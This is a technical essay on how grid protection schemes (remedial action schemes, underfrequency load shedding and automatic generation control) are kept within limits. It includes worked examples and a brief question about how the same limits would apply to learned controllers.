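# How Automatic Grid Schemes Are Kept Within Limits, and What the Same Limits Would Mean for Learned Controllers

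## The three kinds of automatic scheme and the two ways each can do harm

Electric power grids contain automatic equipment that can disconnect a power plant, cut off customers or change a generator's output without a person's approval. The most familiar kind protects single pieces of equipment. For example, when a relay detects a short circuit on a line, circuit breakers disconnect the line. Three other kinds serve the grid as a whole. A remedial action scheme (RAS) detects a predetermined event, often the loss of an important line, and takes a prepared action such as disconnecting a generator. Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) cuts off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. Automatic generation control (AGC) raises and lowers the output of power plants every few seconds. Most of these actions would be failures under normal conditions, so engineers decide in advance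 what each scheme may react to and how much it may do.

### Balance and frequency

A grid's wires store no useful amount of electricity, so generators must produce, at every moment, what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with all the others on the grid, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each interconnected grid as a single large machine. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids.) The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When generators produce too little, the shortfall is drawn from the rotors' energy of motion, so they slow down and frequency drops. When generators produce too much, the rotors speed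 up and frequency rises.

NERC compares this to a water tank. Pumps fill the tank, customers drain it, and the water level shows which is happening faster, so nobody has to meter every tap.

Large grids lose generators daily, and two effects normally stop the resulting fall in frequency within seconds. Electric motors slow down with the grid and draw less power. Governors, which control a generator's speed much as cruise control does a car's, feed more energy to the turbines. These effects only stop the fall; AGC brings frequency back to 60 Hz over the following minutes. If nothing stops the fall, power plants disconnect to protect their own equipment, which removes still more supply, and NERC (2019) warns that widespread blackouts could follow.

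### Contingencies, and how little time they leave

Frequency reflects the overall balance between generation and demand, so it doesn't show when one corridor is carrying more power than its remaining lines could handle if one of them failed. Planners call the sudden loss of a line, a transformer or a generator a contingency, and they study such losses in advance. The usual test, called N-1, is whether the grid can lose any single key component, stay within its limits and keep everyone supplied.

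A corridor that fails the test needs another line, less power on it, or a RAS. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the western grid under NERC, says in its *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) that a RAS is usually the cheapest and quickest of these to build. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 such schemes in North America, including 282 in the West as of April 2016.

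The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming has needed one since the early 1970s. Its four 530 MW units send most of their power west over three long 345 kV lines. Miller, Schloss and colleagues (2009), in *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, explain what happens when a short circuit strikes one of those lines close to the plant:

1. Voltage at the fault drops to zero, and voltage at the generators drops a long way too. The generators can no longer push their full power out, but the turbines keep driving them, so they speed up.
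2. Breakers disconnect the faulty line. Power flows again and the rotors slow, but fewer lines now carry the load, and the rotors start to swing against the rest of the grid.
3. If the plant was lightly loaded, the swings die away. If it was running near the corridor's limit, they grow until the generators fall out of step with the grid.

To prevent the third step in the worst case, the plant has to shed generation within 83 milliseconds (five cycles of the 60 Hz wave) of the start of the fault. For faults close to the plant, the design takes about 61 milliseconds: 16 for the line relays to detect the fault, 20 for the RAS and 25 for the generator's breaker to open.

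Other problems leave more time to act. WECC allows from a few cycles to about a second for most problems of this kind, several seconds for a slow voltage collapse, and up to several minutes for an overheating line. An operator (the person on duty in the control room) might deal with an overheating line by hand, but the other problems develop too quickly for that.

On 13 November 2025, an operator in the same part of Wyoming opened the 500 kV Aeolus–Clover line for planned work. According to the reconstruction in WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), the voltage at the Aeolus end was down to 28% of normal after 344 milliseconds. Other lines then tripped one after another. By 623 milliseconds after the switch opened, northeast Wyoming and southwestern South Dakota had separated from the western grid, and within six seconds that electrical island had collapsed. More than 250,000 customers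 lost power, and nobody in any control room had time to respond.

### Three schemes at work

If one of the 345 kV lines fails while Jim Bridger is running near full output, the RAS trips one of the 530 MW units, and the swings die out. While the grid is healthy, the controller keeps calculating which units it would trip for each line loss on its list, so it has very little left to work out when a line fails and can trip the unit in 20 milliseconds. *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes* (2026), published by the Alberta grid operator AESO, lists comparable western schemes. One trips generation near Midway, in California, when any two of the three Midway–Vincent 500 kV lines are lost.

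The Jim Bridger controller sits in the plant's substation and reports to the control room's energy management system (EMS), the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. The EMS is too slow to do the controller's job. It typically collects data from remote stations every two to four seconds, and WECC estimates that sensing a problem, choosing an action and carrying it out through an EMS takes at least four seconds. The Jim Bridger generators would fall out of step well before then.

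A UFLS relay measures frequency in its own substation and, without any outside signal, opens the breaker on a feeder (the line that supplies a neighbourhood or a factory) when frequency drops below a setting. NERC gives the response time as fractions of a second to seconds. In the Wyoming disturbance, the western grid as a whole lost about 4,850 MW of generation and its frequency fell to 59.758 Hz, which WECC says was still more than 0.25 Hz above the level at which load shedding begins. The first relays must therefore be set to about 59.5 Hz or lower, and in most of the West they did not operate. In the northeastern region, around the island, frequency did reach the settings and relays disconnected customers, but the island still collapsed.

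AGC is the slowest of the three schemes and the only one that runs in the EMS itself. Measurements arrive every two to six seconds. At least every six seconds, the software computes the area control error (ACE), which combines the error in an area's exchange with its neighbours and a term for the frequency error. It then sends signals that raise or lower the output of selected plants. This loop runs continuously, and no single cycle changes much. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is drawing 310, so it is 10 MW short. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, and the area's share of correcting that would be to generate 5 MW less. ACE is therefore −5 MW, which means the area should generate 5 MW more.

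### Failing to act and acting wrongly

Relay engineers classify failures of such equipment as failures of dependability or of security. Dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate when it should, and security, which here has nothing to do with attackers, is the degree of certainty that it will not operate when it should not. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) takes both definitions from an IEEE standard and adds that acting too slowly is a failure of dependability and acting faster than designed is a failure of security.

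The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary defines security a little more exactly, as the probability of no unwanted operation under given conditions over a given time interval (Electropedia, *security of protection*, 1995). The interval matters because a scheme's dependability is tested only when the event it exists for occurs, which may be once in several years, while its security is tested the whole time in between. Until that event occurs, a relay that has lost the ability to act looks the same as a healthy one.

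Both errors do harm, but the harm differs by scheme. If the Jim Bridger RAS fails to act, the plant can fall out of step with the grid. If it acts unnecessarily, the owners lose a 530 MW coal unit, at considerable cost and with some harm to the unit's later reliability. A load-shedding relay that fails lets frequency keep falling towards the point where power plants disconnect, while one that acts wrongly blacks out a neighbourhood unnecessarily. The terms fit AGC more loosely because it is always acting, but it can still leave an imbalance uncorrected or respond to one that doesn't exist. WECC notes that losing data from a single tie line or plant could make other generators raise or lower their output when no change is needed.

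Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes utilities alternating between the two. After a relay misses a fault, engineers make it more sensitive. Several uneventful years later, it trips a healthy line, and they reverse the change. The paper is about relays on single lines, but the same trade-off applies to any scheme with a threshold. Some real faults produce weak signals, and some harmless events, such as routine switching, produce signals that resemble a weak fault. Wherever engineers set the threshold, the scheme will miss some of the faults or act on some of the harmless events.

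Duplicating the equipment runs into the same difficulty. As a made-up example, suppose each controller has a 1% chance of failing when needed and a 1% chance of acting wrongly, and that their faults are independent. If there are two controllers and either can trip the generator, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one acts wrongly is nearly 2%. If both must agree, these figures swap. With three controllers and a two-out-of-three vote, the chances of failing and of acting wrongly are each about 0.03%, which is why Jim Bridger uses this arrangement. This requires a third set of equipment, and the gain disappears if all three share the same wrong setting.

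The Wyoming disturbance was partly a case of this trade-off. PacifiCorp, the utility that owns the Aeolus lines, had a RAS there to trip wind generation if either 500 kV line was lost. Before opening the line, its staff raised the power level at which the scheme becomes active so that the switching would not trigger it, as the scheme's operating manual allowed. This kept the RAS from acting wrongly, but the RAS also did nothing while the voltage collapsed. The staff had studied the grid without the RAS, which should have exposed the danger, but WECC found that nobody had ever enabled the relevant low-voltage alarms in the study software.

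A scheme can be made both more dependable and more secure by giving it more information about the grid. Pond and colleagues argue that modern relays, which can combine several measurements and exchange them quickly, need not sacrifice dependability for security. The history of the Jim Bridger scheme supports them. A scheme has to be designed for the worst case of anything it does not measure, so the earlier, simpler versions tripped generators that could safely have stayed on. Miller and colleagues report that each of the three versions up to 2009 used more information about the grid and could therefore leave more generation running. Each was also more complicated than the last. WECC advises designers to keep complexity to a minimum because somebody has to check the logic, test it and change it safely years later. A more discriminating scheme is harder to review, even with better hardware.

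### Five limits

Five limits cap the damage that either error can do. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes a later form of the scheme in which all five are easy to find.

- The trigger is the measured event or value that makes the scheme act, which at Jim Bridger means the loss of lines on a fixed list.
- The action set is the complete list of things the scheme can command, here the tripping of four coal units and three wind farms and the switching of a few capacitors.
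- Arming puts the scheme in a state in which its trigger will have an effect, and the Jim Bridger controller recalculates the power levels for this every 200 milliseconds.
- Authority is the largest change the scheme can make, in size, rate and number of actions: at most two coal units in one scan of the controller, and at most 627 MW of wind.
- The failure state is what follows when the scheme itself breaks down, and for Jim Bridger it is a cut in the plant's output to 1,300 MW, from a capacity of more than 2,200.

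Engineers can state these limits briefly because they wrote the logic themselves. A learned controller acquires its mapping from measurements to actions through training, and there may be no list of triggers to read. The question is which equivalents of the five limits would let a reviewer approve such a controller, and how much they would reduce its performance.

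## Remedial action schemes: listed triggers and fixed actions

Of the three kinds of scheme, a RAS is the closest to a list of rules that a person could read before switching it on, such as "if these lines fail, trip those generators." For each rule, engineers had to decide how the scheme would recognise that a line had failed, how much generation to trip, and how much would be too much.

### What "predetermined" means

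The North American definition of a remedial action scheme (RAS) determines which equipment needs a formal review. NERC's glossary describes a RAS as a scheme "designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved this wording, which took effect in April 2017. The definition lists tripping or adjusting generation, tripping load and reconfiguring the grid as possible actions, but allows others.

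Fourteen exclusions follow these words because, as Henneberg and Erwin explain, the RAS standards could otherwise apply to common protection and control devices they were never meant to cover. The excluded equipment includes AGC, relays that clear short circuits, and UFLS in which each relay acts on its own. But if a central controller decides which customers to disconnect at low frequency, WECC says the scheme typically counts as a RAS.

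"Predetermined" means that engineers choose the conditions before the scheme enters service. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard that has governed these schemes since January 2021, distinguishes event-based schemes, which respond to specific contingencies, from condition-based schemes, which may not need one. Both "this line has tripped" and "more than 1,000 amps on this line" can therefore be predetermined conditions. The wording seems to rule out a scheme whose conditions change while it runs. A learned controller might satisfy it if training had ended and the mapping from inputs to actions no longer changed, but a controller that kept learning in service would be hard to reconcile with it.

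The definition applies the word only to the conditions, but the paperwork fixes the actions. Before a scheme enters service, its owner has to give a reviewer the conditions it responds to, the actions it will take, and the detection logic with its settings. For a scheme that sheds load or generation, the database entry should include the maximum number of megawatts shed. WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019) lists the changes that require a new review, including any change to the monitored conditions, to the actions or, except to correct errors, to the logic.

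Numerical settings are easier to change. In NERC's examples, an owner can lower the flow at which a scheme becomes active from 500 to 450 MW, or raise a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps, without a new review. But if a scheme monitors two lines and a utility taps one of them to serve a new load, the scheme has three lines to monitor and the owner needs a new review. Exempting numerical settings keeps routine adjustments quick, but changing a number can matter as much as changing the logic. In the Wyoming disturbance, PacifiCorp's staff had made the Aeolus scheme inactive by raising a single power level.

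Other countries use the term differently. In Australia, the electricity market operator's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (AEMO, 2022) define a RAS by its purpose, which is to keep the grid in a satisfactory state after a contingency or return it to one. The definition doesn't contain the word "predetermined", and it includes under-frequency load shedding (UFLS).

### From a lost line to a generator's breaker

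AESO's published list of western schemes has two main entries for the Lower Snake RAS, in Washington State. If both 500 kV lines between Lower Monumental and Little Goose fail, the scheme drops generation at the Little Goose and Lower Granite powerhouses. If the lines between Little Goose and Lower Granite fail, it drops generation only at Lower Granite, since Little Goose still has its lines to Lower Monumental. In both cases, it also sends a signal to the Western Montana RAS.

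The equipment for a scheme like this is often spread over several sites, and a typical sequence is:

1. Devices at the ends of each line detect that the line has opened.
2. Communication channels carry this status to a logic processor, which may be an industrial controller, a protective relay or a computer.
3. The processor looks up the action for that combination of lost lines and for the conditions just before the loss.
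4. It sends trip signals to the power plants, where breakers disconnect the chosen units.

The communication channels are a weak point, and WECC advises designers to make sure that a lost or noisy channel cannot cause a false trip.

### Open-loop and closed-loop triggers

WECC divides triggers into three types. An event-based scheme detects the outage or fault itself, for example from the opening of a breaker, and carries out the prepared action. This is open-loop control, meaning the scheme doesn't measure the effect of its action and adjust the action in response. Event-based triggers are common where instability leaves very little time to act, as at Jim Bridger.

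A parameter-based scheme infers the event from a sudden change in a measurement, such as the power on a line or the phase angle between two substations (how far the voltage wave at one is ahead of that at the other). This is useful when a breaker opens at the far end of a line and no direct signal is available. The scheme is also open-loop and can act quickly enough to prevent instability, but it must distinguish the event from anything else that changes the same measurement. WECC recommends "extreme caution" with settings based on rates of change, because local faults and routine switching can also cause fast changes.

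A response-based scheme works in a closed loop. It measures the grid's behavior, acts, then measures again and acts further if necessary. It can match its action to the size of the disturbance, but WECC says it is usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe one. It suits problems it can correct step by step, such as an overheating line. AEMO describes "runback" schemes that reduce a plant's output when a line carries too much power. They usually take a few seconds to tens of seconds, and sometimes minutes. The plant stays connected, so it can keep supporting the grid's voltage and raise its output again once the problem has passed.

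A reviewer can check an open-loop scheme entry by entry, but the scheme depends heavily on the studies behind it. If the real grid differs from the simulated one, the scheme still takes the action that suited the simulation. A closed-loop scheme can correct for some of that error, but nobody can specify in advance exactly how much it will do, so a reviewer needs the rule for each step and a limit on the total action.

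According to WECC, most event-based and parameter-based schemes use both events and measurements as triggers. Madani, Novosel and colleagues, in *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes (SIPS)*, suggest adding response-based logic to traditional event-based schemes, with local measurements to guard against false operation.

### Detecting that a line is out

Every common way of detecting a lost line can be wrong. The usual method uses auxiliary contacts, small switches that move with a circuit breaker. An "a" contact is closed when the breaker is closed, and a "b" contact is closed when the breaker is open.

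These contacts show the breaker's position, which does not always match the line's status. If a maintenance crew opens the disconnect switches that isolate a breaker and then closes the breaker, the contacts indicate a closed breaker even though no current can pass through it. Some substations therefore have a maintenance switch that staff use to signal to the scheme that the breaker is out of service. But if someone operates this switch by mistake, or leaves it in the wrong position afterwards, a healthy line can appear to be out, and the scheme may trip generators unnecessarily.

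Contacts on the disconnect switches can help, but they can indicate the wrong position if they follow the drive mechanism and it has come loose from the blade. The scheme has to monitor both ends of a line because the line is out of use when either end is open.

Undercurrent detection does not use the contacts. An open line carries very little current, so a relay can treat a low reading as an outage. It can also detect an open breaker at the far end without a communication channel. But a line still energised from one end draws some current, because its conductors store and release charge as the voltage alternates. The relay's setting has to be above this charging current and below the lowest current the line carries in normal service. If a line draws 100 amps with its far end open and never carries less than 300 amps in service, a setting of 200 amps works well.

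On some lines, normal current is harder to distinguish from the current on an open line. WECC warns that normal current may be very low on, for example, short lines and lines where the flow can change direction. When the flow reverses, it passes through zero, so for a while a healthy line looks the same as an open one.

The fastest method detects the command to open the breaker. A protective relay sends that command to the breaker's trip coil, an electromagnet that releases the opening mechanism, and the RAS can detect either the relay's output or the current in the coil. This avoids waiting for the breaker to move and saves one to five cycles, or about 17 to 80 milliseconds. At Jim Bridger, where the limit is 83 milliseconds, a saving of that size could determine whether the scheme works.

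A command to open does not prove that the breaker has opened, however. The coil current also stops once the breaker opens, so the scheme needs another measurement to confirm that the line is still out. A protective relay produces no trip output when an operator opens a healthy line by hand, as happened with the Aeolus–Clover line in Wyoming, so engineers also have to monitor the control switch or the breaker. A detector that measures voltage in the trip circuit may respond falsely to current leaking through the panel's red indicator light, which is one reason WECC usually prefers to measure coil current.

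The remedy for many of these errors is supervision, which means that a second measurement has to agree before the scheme acts. WECC recommends supervising the "b" contact with a measurement of low current or low power. In its simplest form, the logic for one end of a line is:

**end open = ("b" contact closed) AND (current below the setting)**

If a technician leaves the maintenance switch in the wrong position while the line is carrying 700 amps, the contact input indicates an open breaker, but the scheme does nothing because the current is far above the setting. It also does nothing when the flow on a healthy line passes through zero, because the contact still indicates a closed breaker. Requiring both measurements to indicate an open breaker guards against false triggers, since they tend to fail for different reasons. A scheme that monitors both ends treats the line as out if either end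 is open.

Supervision makes a scheme more secure but less dependable. If the undercurrent relay is stuck at a high reading, the scheme will fail to respond to a real outage at that end. Supervision also takes time, because current stops only after the breaker interrupts it. A very fast scheme may have to act on the trip command and use the contacts or current afterwards to track the line's status.

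Both WECC and NERC nevertheless want detection to favour security over dependability. NERC notes that a false operation often does the most harm when it sets off all of a scheme's programmed actions at once. Owners can recover much of the lost dependability with duplicate equipment. WECC's advice on detection lists precautions but gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show which method goes wrong most often.

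### The smallest sufficient action and the largest acceptable one

Planners use simulations to decide how much generation or load a scheme should trip. They remove the lines in question from a model of a heavily loaded grid and check whether the generators stay in step and whether voltages and line flows stay within their limits. If not, they repeat the simulation with more generation or load tripped until the results are acceptable. The smallest amount that works is the minimum action. It may differ for each contingency, and it also depends on how heavily loaded the lines were beforehand.

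Tripping somewhat more than the minimum often improves the result, but tripping too much causes new problems. WECC gives the example of high voltage after excessive load shedding. Voltage tends to fall along lines that carry a lot of power, so utilities connect capacitors to support it. If a scheme then disconnects many customers, the lines carry less power but the capacitors stay connected, so voltage rises. A scheme meant to correct low voltage can therefore push it above the upper limit. Tripping too much generation lowers the whole grid's frequency.

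Studies therefore identify the smallest sufficient action and the largest acceptable one, and the design has to fall between them. WECC recommends exceeding the minimum by enough that the action is still sufficient after the worst credible failure in the scheme's own equipment, usually the failure of one component. A larger action may still be within limits, but it makes the scheme more expensive and complicated, and it disconnects more customers or uses more of the generating reserve.

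The effect of a fixed action can change over time. A breaker that once disconnected 40 MW of customers may disconnect 60 MW after ten years of new construction. NERC points out that load growth can make a false operation exceed equipment ratings. Other changes can use up the scheme's margin, so that it sheds too little if one block of load fails to trip. NERC's standard therefore requires planners to evaluate each scheme at least every five years.

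Tripping a battery that is supplying 100 MW removes generation, but tripping it while it is charging at 100 MW removes load, and a battery can switch between the two within a day. WECC says that engineers will have to adapt their hardware to tell these cases apart, for example by measuring the direction of power. Two schemes can also rely on the same generator. If one has already tripped it, the other can get no further reduction from it and may fall short of its own minimum.

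### The western cap on tripping generation

Grid frequency sets one upper limit on how much generation a RAS in the West can trip. RAS studies usually concentrate on the first moments after a fault, when generators may fall out of step. WECC asks designers to consider the period from 5 to 10 seconds after the event as well, when a large loss of generation could lower frequency enough to set off UFLS, which would black out customers across the West even if the scheme had kept a power plant stable.

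WECC's guide therefore says that a scheme should never trip more generation than the Resource Loss Protection Criteria, the sudden loss that planners prepare the interconnection to withstand, unless it also sheds enough firm load (customers who have not agreed to interruptions) to match the excess. NERC's *Proposed Resource Loss Protection Criteria* (2018) put the figure for the West at 2,850 MW. A scheme that tripped 3,200 MW of generation would therefore also have to shed 350 MW of firm load to keep the net loss within 2,850 MW.

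NERC's calculation adds the two largest losses of generation that single contingencies could cause, which in the West were 1,505 and 1,344 MW, for a total of 2,849 MW. It compares this sum with the largest loss that a RAS would cause after a double contingency, which was 2,850 MW, and uses the larger number. An existing RAS therefore set the limit for the others, by a margin of 1 MW. Under this formula alone, a larger scheme would raise the limit, so the cap restrains new schemes only if reviewers apply it before approving them. WECC also describes its guide as containing recommendations and no requirements, so the guide's wording is weaker than it sounds.

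WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Presentation* (2026) reports 1,120 MW of lost demand as well as the lost generation. Subtracting the lost demand gives a net loss of nearly 3,800 MW, about a third more than the 2018 figure of 2,850 MW, yet load-shedding relays in most of the West did not operate. This suggests the 2018 figure left some margin under that day's conditions. The event is weak evidence for a higher cap, because the outcome depends on which generators and batteries are running and how quickly they can respond, and because frequency fell faster than in any event WECC had previously recorded.

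Madani and colleagues note that generation tripping may be common practice in one interconnected grid but unacceptable for certain levels of contingency in another. They add that where geography or cost rules out a second route from a power plant, its owner may accept some risk to the plant as long as the scheme doesn't endanger the rest of the grid.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A group of power plants sends 2,000 MW to a distant city along a path of several lines. Studies show that if lines 1 and 2 both fail, the path can carry only 1,400 MW without the generators falling out of step. The scheme must therefore trip at least:

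2,000 MW − 1,400 MW = 600 MW

The plants have 250 MW units, all running at full output, and each unit has its own breaker. For simplicity, assume that each megawatt of tripped generation takes one megawatt off the path, although in reality other generators on the same side would make up for some of the loss. Tripping two units removes 500 MW and leaves 1,500 MW on the path, which is 100 MW too much. Tripping three removes 750 MW and leaves 1,250 MW, so three units are enough.

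But if one of the three breakers fails to open, the scheme removes only 500 MW and the remaining generators fall out of step. WECC treats a stuck breaker as a credible failure that the design has to allow for. One of the remedies it accepts is to trip extra generation equal to the largest unit that might fail to trip. With a fourth unit on the list, the scheme removes 1,000 MW if every breaker opens and 750 MW if one of them sticks. Suppose the studies also show that the grid can tolerate the loss of up to 1,200 MW. The entry in the scheme's logic table would then be:

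| Lines lost | Path flow before the loss | Units to trip | Minimum action at 2,000 MW | Removed if all breakers open | Removed if one breaker sticks | Largest acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Above 1,900 MW, up to 2,000 MW | A, B, C and D | 600 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW | 1,200 MW |

At flows from 1,650 to 1,900 MW, three units are enough even if one breaker sticks, so that range would have its own row.

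Because breakers rarely stick, the scheme will usually trip 400 MW more than it needs to. Of that, 150 MW is because the units come in blocks of 250 MW, and the other 250 MW is to cover a stuck breaker. The owner could avoid tripping the fourth unit by holding the path to 1,900 MW, but would then deliver 100 MW less at busy times to avoid a loss that might occur once in several years. The scheme could instead have a backup that opens a different breaker when the first one sticks. Henneberg and Erwin mention schemes that trip the high-voltage side of a transformer if the low-voltage side fails to open. This takes longer, and WECC warns that the delay may be too much for a scheme that has to prevent instability.

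If the largest acceptable action were 900 MW, tripping four 250 MW units would exceed it, and tripping three would not cover a stuck breaker. The owner would then have to lower the flow, arrange a sufficiently fast backup or find smaller blocks of generation to trip.

The row is also valid only for the grid the planners studied. If line 3 is out for maintenance when lines 1 and 2 fail, the path may be unable to carry 1,400 MW, and tripping four units may not be enough. AEMO says schemes of this type generally need the most scrutiny and can be difficult to manage during planned and unplanned outages.

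Engineers could add rows for those conditions, but the table would grow quickly. A path of six lines has 15 possible pairs of lost lines. Allowing for any one line to be out of service beforehand adds 60 cases, and dividing each case into three ranges of flow brings the total to 225 rows, all of which engineers would have to support with studies. For conditions without a row, operators can reduce the flow until the grid could survive the loss of the lines without the scheme.

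## Load-shedding relays: frequency thresholds and fixed blocks

Engineers cannot write a RAS entry for every combination of failures. UFLS covers the rest, because a shortage of generation lowers frequency whatever its cause. NERC's continent-wide standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, treats load shedding as a last resort for preserving the system.

### What the relay does

A UFLS relay typically sits in a substation beside the breaker it controls. Its main settings are a frequency threshold and a delay, and it works in three steps:

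1. The relay calculates frequency from the local voltage wave, for example by timing each cycle. A cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 16.86 milliseconds at 59.3 Hz.
2. When frequency falls below the threshold, a timer starts. If frequency recovers before the timer runs out, the relay resets and nothing happens.
3. If frequency is still low when the timer runs out, the relay opens the breaker and everyone on that feeder loses power.

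Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so hundreds of separate relays will act in a planned order if engineers give them different thresholds. A basic UFLS relay therefore does not need to send or receive messages and, unlike a RAS spread over several substations, has no communication channel that can fail.

A basic relay also does not reconnect customers. If they came back before generators had made up the shortage, frequency would fall again. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), the rules of the company that operates most of the Texas grid, therefore require utilities to coordinate all reconnection with ERCOT. A utility may move the outage from one neighbourhood to another to share the burden, but it needs ERCOT's approval to reduce the total disconnected load.

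### Guarding against false readings

The delay protects against brief measurement errors. A short circuit can abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave. If the shift stretches one cycle by 10 degrees, or 1/36 of its length, a relay that timed only that cycle would calculate a frequency of 58.4 Hz, even though no generator had slowed down. Requiring the measured frequency to stay low for several cycles removes most errors of this kind. NERC's stricter standard for the Northeast sets a minimum relay delay of 0.1 seconds, or six cycles.

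A delay of that length does not help with large motors. When a substation loses its transmission supply, the motors on its feeders keep turning for a while and act as small generators. They maintain some voltage as they slow down, and its frequency falls with their speed. The relay measures this fall in frequency, which is unrelated to the rest of the grid. If the relay opens the feeder's breaker and locks it out, customers stay disconnected even after the transmission supply returns.

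The usual remedy is to block the relay when voltage is low. The blocking level has to be higher than the voltage that coasting motors can sustain, for which NERC gives 70% of normal as an example. It also has to be lower than any voltage at which the relay might need to act in a real emergency, because voltage and frequency can fall together and a blocked relay would do nothing. Underground cables narrow the range between these two limits because they help the motors sustain a higher voltage.

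Some relays also measure how quickly frequency is falling, so that they can act on a severe shortage before frequency gets very low. An earlier edition of NERC's northeastern standard included rate-of-change settings for Québec as well as frequency thresholds. TDOWG (2021), a Western Australian working group, listed rate-of-change triggers among the measures utilities were considering or introducing.

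These rate-of-change elements are especially prone to false trips. The stretched cycle in the example above would register as a drop of 1.6 Hz in a sixtieth of a second, or nearly 100 Hz per second, while a real decline of even 1 or 2 Hz per second is severe. Measuring over more cycles or also requiring frequency to be low reduces the error, but both use up some of the time the element was meant to save. To guard against similar errors, ERCOT requires the frequency relays that protect power plants to filter their measurements or wait, and prohibits them from tripping a plant on an instantaneous reading.

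### The Texas programme

ERCOT requires relays on at least 25% of the system's load at all times. Each transmission operator has to shed at least the following shares of its load, counted as running totals:

| Frequency threshold | Total shed, August 2026 rules | Total shed, replacement rules |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | 15% | 20% |
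| 58.5 Hz | 25% | 25% |
| Relay delay | At most 30 cycles (0.5 s) | 6 to 30 cycles (0.1 to 0.5 s) |

The replacement rules take effect once ERCOT has implemented them, but no earlier than 1 October 2026. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes the change as a move from three stages to five. The August 2026 rules already list five thresholds, but the required total rises at only three of them, by as much as 10% of load. Under the replacement rules, every step is 5%.

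ERCOT allows another ten cycles for breakers and auxiliary equipment to operate. With the slowest permitted relay, customers can therefore lose power as late as 40 cycles, or two-thirds of a second, after frequency reaches the relay's threshold.

Frequency could also stop falling at, say, 59.35 Hz, which is too high to trigger any of the five stages. Conventional power plants in Texas may disconnect after nine minutes at or below 59.4 Hz, so the grid cannot stay there for long. ERCOT has slower "anti-stall" stages for this case. They shed 1.5% of load after frequency has been at 59.5 Hz or below for 90 seconds, and another 1.5% after both 120 and 150 seconds. These stages are optional under the August rules, but a pending revision would make them compulsory.

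The nine-minute limit is one of a second set of thresholds, for power plants, which must fit around the first. The lower the frequency, the sooner a plant's relays may disconnect it: after 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, after two seconds at 58.0 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz. All five load-shedding stages are above 58.4 Hz, so the scheme disconnects some customers first and the plants can keep supplying the rest. Some older plants cannot tolerate frequencies that low. For any such non-nuclear plant in the Northeast, NERC requires extra load shedding equal to the plant's average output, at a stage chosen to offset its early loss.

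### How fast frequency falls

Whether these stages act in time depends on how much energy the spinning rotors hold. Engineers express this as the inertia constant, H, which is the rotors' kinetic energy at normal speed divided by a reference power. The reference is often the generators' rated capacity, but this section uses the load to simplify the arithmetic. H is then the number of seconds the rotors could supply all customers if all their energy were usable. On a grid with 10,000 MW of load and an H of 4 seconds, the rotors hold 40,000 megawatt-seconds.

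A rotor's energy rises with the square of its speed. If L is the load, f the frequency and f0 the normal frequency, the energy stored in the rotors is:

E = H × L × (f/f0)²

When generation falls short of load by an amount D, the rotors supply the difference and lose energy at the rate D:

dE/dt = −D

Near normal frequency, differentiating the first equation gives:

dE/dt = (2 × H × L / f0) × df/dt

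Setting the two expressions for dE/dt equal gives the initial rate of decline:

**df/dt = −(D/L) × f0/(2H)**

The factor of 2 appears because a rotor's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed. If the 10,000 MW grid is 2,000 MW short, its rotors lose 2,000 of their 40,000 megawatt-seconds in the first second, which is 5%. Losing 5% of their energy slows them by about 2.5%, so the frequency falls from 60 Hz by about 1.5 Hz.

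The formula gives only the initial rate, before governors and motors respond. H also changes depending on which generators are running. When one trips, the grid loses the energy stored in its rotor. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotor. If H fell from 4 seconds to 2, the same shortage would make frequency fall twice as fast.

A fast decline in frequency can itself cause generators to disconnect. AEMO reports wide agreement that coal and gas generators are not designed to stay connected if frequency changes much faster than 1 Hz per second, although even the manufacturers don't know the exact limits well. A 20% shortage on the example grid makes frequency fall faster than that, so some plants might disconnect before the relays had finished shedding load.

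### Two cases worked by hand

Suppose a 60 Hz grid has an inertia constant H of 4 seconds and two blocks of feeders, each carrying 10% of the load. The relays on the first block have a threshold of 59.5 Hz and those on the second 59.3 Hz. Each block disconnects 0.2 seconds after frequency reaches its threshold. If we ignore governors and the drop in the motors' demand, and express every shortage as a share of the original load, each percentage point of shortage lowers frequency by 0.075 Hz per second.

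| | 20% shortage | 12% shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of decline | 1.5 Hz/s | 0.9 Hz/s |
| Frequency reaches 59.5 Hz | 0.33 s | 0.56 s |
| First block disconnects | 0.53 s, at 59.20 Hz | 0.76 s, at 59.32 Hz |
| Shortage after the first block | 10% | 2% |
| Frequency reaches 59.3 Hz | 0.47 s | 0.89 s |
| Second block disconnects | 0.67 s, at 59.10 Hz | 1.09 s, at 59.27 Hz |
| Final balance | None short, none over | 8% too much generation |

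With a 20% shortage, frequency passes the second threshold before the first block has disconnected. This does no harm because the two blocks together exactly match the shortage. Frequency stops falling at 59.1 Hz and stays there until generators raise their output.

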